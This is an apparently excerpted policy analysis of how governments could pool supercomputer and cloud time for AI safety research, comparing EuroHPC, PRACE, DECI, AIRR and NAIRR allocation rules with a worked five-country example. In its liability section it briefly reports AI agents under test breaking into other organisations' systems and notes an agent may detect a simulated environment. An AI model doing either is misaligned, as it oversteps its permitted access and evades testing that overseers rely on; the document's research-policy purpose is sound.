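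EuroHPC later moved the deadline for the large projects again, to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The bidders for these projects include a consortium of the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, with construction beginning that year.

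## Applying the European rules to a shared pool for AI safety research

By late November 2026, governments were giving AI safety researchers computing time through national schemes and one international fund. But no group of states seems to have pooled time on its own machines for these researchers, as European states have done for science in general since 2005.

### What safety researchers can already use

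Britain's national scheme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). One of its machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 H100 GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Running continuously, it would yield about 48 million GPU hours a year. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees dedicated computing time for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models.

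Researchers outside AISI have to apply. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes how those based in the UK can get up to 10,000 GPU hours for three months. In 2026 the UK government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU hours in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. That is about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, but safety researchers probably had to compete for it with other AI researchers. The 2025 launch call had four priorities: fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. A safety project might have fitted under the first or the last.

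The United States set up the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Its first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", which included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and protecting them against attacks. Thirty-five projects won computing time, eight of them on machines supported by the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* mentions studies of language model safety among them. Safety later became one of several priorities, and Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists it alongside cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and climate.

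NAIRR depends on contributions in kind, as PRACE did. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), from the grants directory Granted, describes the pilot as a federation of federal supercomputers and company cloud credits that relies on a small staff and the providers' goodwill. On 1 September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US research funder behind it, made NAIRR permanent with a five-year agreement worth $35 million. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* had reported that NSF was looking for an organisation to run an operations centre, so the money probably pays more for staff and services than for machines.

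EuroHPC's breakdown of winning projects by field doesn't separate AI safety from the rest of computer science, so it can't show whether any safety project has won time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in 2025. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists British, Canadian and Australian public bodies among the funders, along with charities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). In its first round, the fund gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, subject to background checks, and AISI staff could combine cash, cloud credits and expert help to suit each project. At the launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million in AWS credits and invited other governments to join.

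Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports over 800 applications from 42 countries. About one in thirteen succeeded. Most applicants presumably wanted money for salaries, so the count doesn't measure demand for computing time. Griffin also expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but AISI now considers a similar programme that year unlikely.

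Governments also cooperate through a network of AI safety institutes, founded in 2024. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the UK took over as coordinator. The network's recent meetings in San Diego and Seoul dealt mainly with how to evaluate AI models, and sharing machines doesn't seem to have been on the agenda.

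### What others have proposed

*Compute for Good* sets out ways to use EuroHPC's machines for research on trustworthy AI. It recommends lowering the minimum size for AI projects so that more researchers can take part, including academics with small AI projects, who have no suitable access mode at EuroHPC. It also recommends giving the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable AI models, a discretionary fund of computing time for evaluating those models. AISI has a similar guarantee of computing time in Britain.

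*Compute for Good* also suggests using the AI Factories to test what a "CERN for AI" could look like. The name comes from the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants such an institution to have trustworthy AI as its core mission and €35 billion over three years. Its paper *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips at no more than five sites, which it puts at ten times the scale of EuroHPC's AI Factories. The centre's *EU needs a CERN moment* argues that EuroHPC has been too small to produce competitive advanced AI.

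That may be true of building frontier models, but many safety experiments need far less computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs, for example, took about 20,000 GPU hours. EuroHPC's size is therefore a weaker objection to a pool for safety research than to a European rival to the largest AI companies.

The Commission's scientific advisers have proposed a more modest institute, spread across several countries, to give academics computing power and data. According to Science|Business, critics object that it is too narrow and too dispersed, and that it has no concrete budget. The institute is meant to speed up science with AI, so safety would not be its main work.

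Chatham House observed that no single global institution exists to research safer AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues that a "CERN for AI" lacks support mainly because there is no detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states. A shared pool could lack support for the same reason, but it would be simpler, since states would only have to pool hours on machines they already own. DECI, PRACE and EuroHPC offer three ways to divide those hours.

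### Three rules applied to one pool

Suppose five countries create a pool of 10 million GPU hours for AI safety research. This is about a fifth of what Isambard-AI could provide in a year, and enough for 500 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. Country A contributes 5 million hours, B contributes 3 million, C and D contribute 1 million each, and E has no machine to contribute. Judges who looked only at merit would give C's researchers three times what C contributed. The table shows what each country's researchers would get, in millions of GPU hours.

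| Country | Contribution | Merit alone | 70% guarantee | Hosts keep half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2.52 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| E | 0 | 1.5 | 1.18 | 0.75 |

The "merit alone" column follows PRACE's original rule. A loses a net 2 million hours, B loses 1 million, C gains 2 million and E gains 1.5 million.

DECI's guarantee gives A 3.5 million hours, B 2.1 million, and C and D 0.7 million each, which leaves 3 million. Only C and E have projects that deserve more on merit than their guarantees cover. C is short by 2.3 million hours and E by 1.5 million, a total of 3.8 million. Each therefore gets 3 ÷ 3.8, or about 79 per cent, of its shortfall. For C, this adds 1.82 million hours to the guaranteed 0.7 million.

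In the last column, which resembles EuroHPC, each host keeps half its hours and judges award the other half, 5 million in total, on merit. A keeps 2.5 million hours and wins 30 per cent of the shared 5 million, which is 1.5 million.

The guarantee moves 0.8 million hours away from the projects the judges would have chosen, while the EuroHPC rule, which lets hosts keep half, moves 1.75 million. The guarantee moves fewer because the hours that A's researchers win on merit count towards it. Under the EuroHPC rule, A gets its half in addition to the hours they win.

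The guarantee might do even less harm in practice. A's researchers have only 3 million hours' worth of projects that deserve to win. If A handed back the half million hours it didn't need, and B and D did the same, the result would be the same as allocating all the time on merit. DECI's countries often left hours unclaimed because they had too few projects. But A's ministry might still prefer to give its spare hours to weaker domestic projects.

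A host that keeps half its hours can also use them for whatever it likes. If the hosts spend their halves on chemistry or chatbots, safety researchers get only 5 million hours. To put 10 million hours into the common competition, the hosts would need to set aside 20 million.

The last column also leaves out that the EU pays for EuroHPC's common half. In this pool, the hosts would donate the common half, as PRACE's hosts did. A would contribute 2.5 million hours, and its researchers would win back 1.5 million.

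None of the three rules stops a country from free riding. D contributes 1 million hours and gets back at most 0.75 million. If D kept its machine to itself and its researchers could still win 5 per cent of the remaining 9 million hours on merit, D would have 1.45 million. D would also gain by leaving under the other two rules. PRACE's later rule, which let only contributors' researchers lead projects, would remove most of this incentive. But E, which has no machine, would then have to contribute something else to take part.

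Safety research gives hosts a reason to care less about their balance. If C's researchers find a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, people in A benefit too, regardless of who used A's machine. The same argument applied to climate science and drug research, but PRACE's hosts still complained about Britain. A finance ministry can count the hours its country gives away much more easily than it can measure the harm that foreign research prevents.

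In the example, every GPU hour counts equally. If A offered new chips and B offered old ones, the countries would need an exchange rate like DECI's.

### Decisions that take months

EuroHPC promises access to its Regular awards within four months, but it scheduled projects from the 5 September 2025 deadline to start on 15 February 2026, more than five months later. That is too long for a team that wants to test a newly released model, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the team gets its computing hours.

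The closest European remedies are PRACE's fast track for COVID-19 research and EuroHPC's AI modes for companies. PRACE's hosts agreed that the epidemic was an emergency, but a pool's members might not agree on what is urgent in AI safety, where new models come out all the time. A pool could also approve small safety projects without ranking them, as EuroHPC does for companies, if it had enough hours for all of them.

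Britain and the United States have tried other ways to speed up decisions. NAIRR's permanent version allocates time monthly, according to Granted. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) records that the 2026 open access call used distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. This means the organisers don't have to find dozens of outside experts, which took DECI a couple of months. But applicants compete for the same hours, so they have a reason to mark each other down. They also read each other's unpublished ideas, and some ideas for attacking AI systems could be dangerous to share.

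A pool could also give some of its hours in advance to a body that hands them out as needed. EuroHPC does something similar for projects it considers strategic. In October 2026, its governing board endorsed Destination Earth for another two years of computing time, covering 2027 and 2028. If the ten members of the AI network had 2 million of the pool's 10 million hours, they could start testing a new model within days of its release.

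That arrangement also has drawbacks. The institutes would choose their own projects, so independent researchers could lose out to government testers. Demand would also be uneven, with a rush after each major release and idle machines in between. The institutes would have to release unused hours every month or so, before they went to waste. EuroHPC's staff described time awarded without a competition as "a small percentage" for exceptional cases (EuroHPC JU, 2021). An AI safety pool would probably need such time much more often.

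### Findings that are dangerous to publish

The 2021 regulation's only exemption from open science protects small companies' commercial secrets. A university group that finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon would therefore not be exempt, even on public safety grounds.

Most safety research doesn't raise this problem, and openness lets other researchers check the results and lets the hosts see that a project used its hours as promised. But some findings consist of instructions for doing harm, such as a set of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards. The developer needs these at once, while everyone else could wait until the developer has fixed the flaw, or might never need the details.

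In the EuroHPC regulation, the Council of the European Union asked the governing board to define the detailed open-science rules, so the board could let a project publish its methods and general conclusions but withhold the dangerous parts. EuroHPC must also protect sensitive information whose disclosure could harm its members or participants. That duty might not cover a dangerous finding, which might not harm either group in particular.

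In the 2026 amendment, the Council of the European Union dropped the requirement that EuroHPC's machines focus on civilian applications and told the governing board to write separate access rules for security-related projects at the gigafactories. Dangerous safety tests could plausibly count as security work. They might then fall under secrecy rules designed for defence projects, and researchers in other member countries could have trouble seeing the results.

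Someone also has to decide what is too dangerous to publish. If the project's leader decides, she could hide weak results by calling them hazardous. If AISI or its American counterpart decides, foreign researchers may suspect it of protecting its own country's companies. A small panel from several countries could read the full report in confidence and publish a summary. This would take experts' time, but it would at least stop a project from using 500,000 GPU hours without reporting its results to anyone.

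### No common law or budget

EuroHPC has EU law, a court and the EU budget behind it, but the ten members of the AI network have no shared equivalents.

EuroHPC can admit users from other countries as exceptions or under cooperation agreements, but the EU would decide case by case who could take part. The UK and US schemes are no more open. AIRR's small awards are for researchers based in the UK, and UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* describes NAIRR as a service for US researchers. The UK promised in its roadmap to form partnerships with like-minded countries and their computing centres to widen access to machines. A pool could grow out of such partnerships, but each government would first have to open its own scheme.

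States can share machines without a treaty, as they did through DECI and PRACE. A few safety institutes could start as DECI's countries did, by offering hours for a single round. But both European schemes relied on EU grants to pay their staff, and DECI's partners trusted each other partly because the amounts at stake were small. Ten million GPU hours is worth much more, and the partners would include countries that compete in AI.

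The United States might be a difficult partner. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, said in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for sound measurement. This doesn't rule out sharing machines, but it suggests that any American contribution would have to serve American aims, which could change with the government.

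The Alignment Project is the best evidence that governments can put money into a common fund without a treaty. Its partners had to agree only on grants for one round, and they would find it harder to agree on each country's share of a permanent budget. Suppose the five countries in the example set up a fund to pay for the common half of their pool, at an invented price of £3 per GPU hour. The 5 million hours would cost £15 million, or £3 million per country if split equally. A and C, whose researchers win 1.5 million hours each, would pay £2 an hour. E would pay £4 and D would pay £12, so both would do better to buy their own hours at £3.

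The countries could instead pay for the computer time their researchers win, but then a country would pay more for having better researchers, and E might discourage its own from applying. The EU avoids much of this argument because its members agree their payments to the EU budget separately, for everything the EU does. The members of an AI safety pool would have no wider agreement in which gains elsewhere could offset a loss in the pool.

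### Reviewers with ties to AI companies

AI safety is a young field, and many of its experts have worked for the companies whose models they study. AISI advertises that its technical staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also help fund the Alignment Project, which supports research on making models like theirs safe. A losing applicant whose project would have embarrassed one of these companies might reasonably wonder whether the company influenced the decision, though none of this proves that companies do.

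PRACE's safeguards only partly suit a shared pool for AI safety research. Its anonymous reviews and right to reply guard against error and a single hostile reviewer. They don't help much when most qualified reviewers own shares in the same few companies, and anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to check reviewers' financial interests.

Under the EU's rules for gigafactories, if a consortium includes a technology supplier, such as a chip maker, its agreement with EuroHPC must contain "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards". These apply to a supplier that might sell to a gigafactory it partly controls, but not to a scientist who reviews a test of her former employer's model. People can also complain to the EU's Ombudsman about EuroHPC's decisions, while a pool outside the EU would have to create its own check of this kind.

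A pool could bar people from reviewing a project about a company if they have worked for or invested in that company or a direct competitor within the past few years. It could publish the reviewers' interests as a group without revealing who reviewed which project. A strict rule would exclude many of the people who understand the work best. Experts from nearby fields, such as computer security or statistics, could replace some of them, though they might be slower to see why an experiment matters.

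### Machine time without the model

A chemist who is awarded time on a supercomputer usually has everything else she needs, but a safety researcher may not have the model she wants to study. She can download the model and run it on the pool's machines if the developer has published its weights, but otherwise extra GPU hours won't give her access to it.

NAIRR partly fills this gap with credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' interfaces, and the Alignment Project can provide similar credits. With these, a researcher can send a model questions and study its answers, but she normally can't record or change the values passed between its layers. The developer may also replace the model during a study, after which nobody can repeat the earlier experiments.

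The closest remedy in Europe is EuroHPC's planned competition for open frontier models. The pool's researchers could study a winning model in full if EuroHPC decides that "open" includes the weights. But that model might behave quite differently from the closed models that most people use, and other companies could still keep theirs closed.

A company could instead put its weights on a host's machine and let approved researchers study them there. EuroHPC's hosts already have to protect trade secrets. But storing files that could be worth billions on a supercomputer open to thousands of users is risky, and the company would have to trust a foreign state as well as the computing centre. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* plans for several levels of security, which would suit this work better than one set of rules for all users. Brundage describes the underlying difficulty as letting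 sceptical outsiders verify a system's safety without compromising its security. Solving it would require agreements with the developers and probably separate, closely guarded machines, neither of which the shared pool could provide just by adding hours.

Even so, a lot of safety research can use open models, including most experiments that train a model from scratch. A pool would be useful for that work from the first day.

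### Who pays if a test goes wrong

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. If that happened on a pooled machine, a researcher in one country, using a computer in a second, could cause damage in a third.

EuroHPC's rules deal with part of the problem. The hosting agreement must set out who is liable for what in operating the machine. Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC isn't liable for damage caused by how the host runs the machine, so the host bears that loss unless it can recover the money from someone else. The regulation doesn't address harm caused by a user's AI agent. The gigafactory rules require liability conditions only "where appropriate". In a gigafactory with sites in several countries, each host is separately responsible to the EU, but only for the EU money it received.

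A host would take on risk for research it didn't choose, and its lawyers might refuse. The host could reduce the risk by running agents on nodes with no internet connection and by letting staff stop any job immediately. The technical assessment could include a check of these arrangements. But some tests need an agent to use websites or other outside tools, because researchers want to know how it behaves in realistic conditions. A simulated internet is safer, but building a convincing one takes work, and a capable agent may notice that it isn't real.

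Hosts could also require the researcher's institution to pay for any damage. A large university might accept this, but a small charity or an independent researcher couldn't afford to, and they are among those a pool is meant to help. A common insurance fund would spread the cost, if the members could agree on how much to contribute. Insurers would have little experience to base a price on.

Letting each host refuse projects it considers too dangerous would be simpler. DECI's centres could already restrict who used their machines. A host could misuse that power to block research that might embarrass its own companies. It should therefore have to give a written reason, and the pool should try to move the project to another machine. If every host refused, the project would probably need a specialised laboratory anyway.

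### Buying cloud time from a common fund

Governments could avoid many of these difficulties by pooling money and buying computing time from commercial cloud providers. Each country would pay in pounds or dollars, so nobody would need to convert one machine's hours into another's. A country without a supercomputer could join on the same terms as the others.

It would also be quick. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) invited small and medium-sized companies to apply for up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project, to spend with one or more approved providers. The call was open from 17 to 24 July 2026, and the government planned to set up the winners' projects in August. This was a pilot in one country, and a fund backed by several governments might take longer to make decisions, but it wouldn't have to wait for a host to free up its machine.

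The cost is harder to compare, because the government gives its credits in pounds and the number of hours they buy depends on the provider. Isambard-AI gives a rough idea of what public hours cost. AIRR's £300 million first phase consisted of Isambard-AI and Dawn, a machine in Cambridge. If all the money had gone on Isambard-AI and it ran non-stop for five years, each GPU hour would cost about £1.26. The true figure could be lower, because Dawn took some of the money, or higher, because the £300 million may not include five years of electricity and staff, and no machine is busy all the time. If researchers used only 80 per cent of the hours, each hour used would cost £1.57.

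At £1.26 an hour, the invented pool of 10 million hours is worth £12.6 million. Buying the same hours from a cloud provider would cost £20 million at an invented price of £2 an hour, or £40 million at £4. The Alignment Project's entire first round cost a little over £27 million. At £3 an hour, its AWS credits of up to £5 million would buy up to about 1.7 million GPU hours. Split equally among 60 projects, that is about 28,000 hours each, enough for one training run like those of Tice and colleagues, with some left over.

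On these figures, a government that already owns a suitable machine can supply hours more cheaply than it can buy them, but only if its own researchers don't need those hours. The UK government admitted in its roadmap that Britain's public research machines are routinely oversubscribed. If a host lends an hour that a domestic project would have used, it loses the value of that project and also pays for the electricity. A host can't save idle hours for later, whereas a fund that buys cloud time can pay for what researchers use and keep the rest of its money.

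The type of work matters too. The UK plans to keep dedicated supercomputers for training models and for critical work, and to use the cloud for sudden peaks in demand, for running finished models and for work that can be split among separate machines. Under that division, a study that trains dozens of models from scratch would use the supercomputers, while evaluating a newly released model would often suit the cloud. A pool could therefore take most of its training hours from hosts and keep a smaller cash fund for urgent tests. It would then have to manage two sets of rules, and some countries would want to contribute only hours.

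Cloud providers have their own conflicts of interest. AWS and Microsoft both fund the Alignment Project and both sell access to AI models, so a researcher might have to use a company's computers to run tests that could embarrass it. The provider's terms of use may also forbid experiments with dangerous capabilities, or with agents that attack other systems, even when the target is simulated. A fund that used several providers could move a project from one to another, and a public machine could run projects that no company would accept. Liability would remain a problem with cloud credits, because the provider, like a host, will try to leave it with the customer.

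A common fund is also easier to cut. PRACE's hosts had machines in place and had pledged hours for five years, whereas a government can stop paying for cloud credits at the next budget. The gigafactory regulation offers a possible compromise, because it lets the EU commit to buying computing time for at least five years without paying towards the machine. States that want an AI safety pool could sign a similar long-term contract with a public centre or a company. They would get a guaranteed supply of hours without hosting anything, but they'd have to agree now on a price for GPU hours in 2031, when today's chips will be old and much cheaper to rent.
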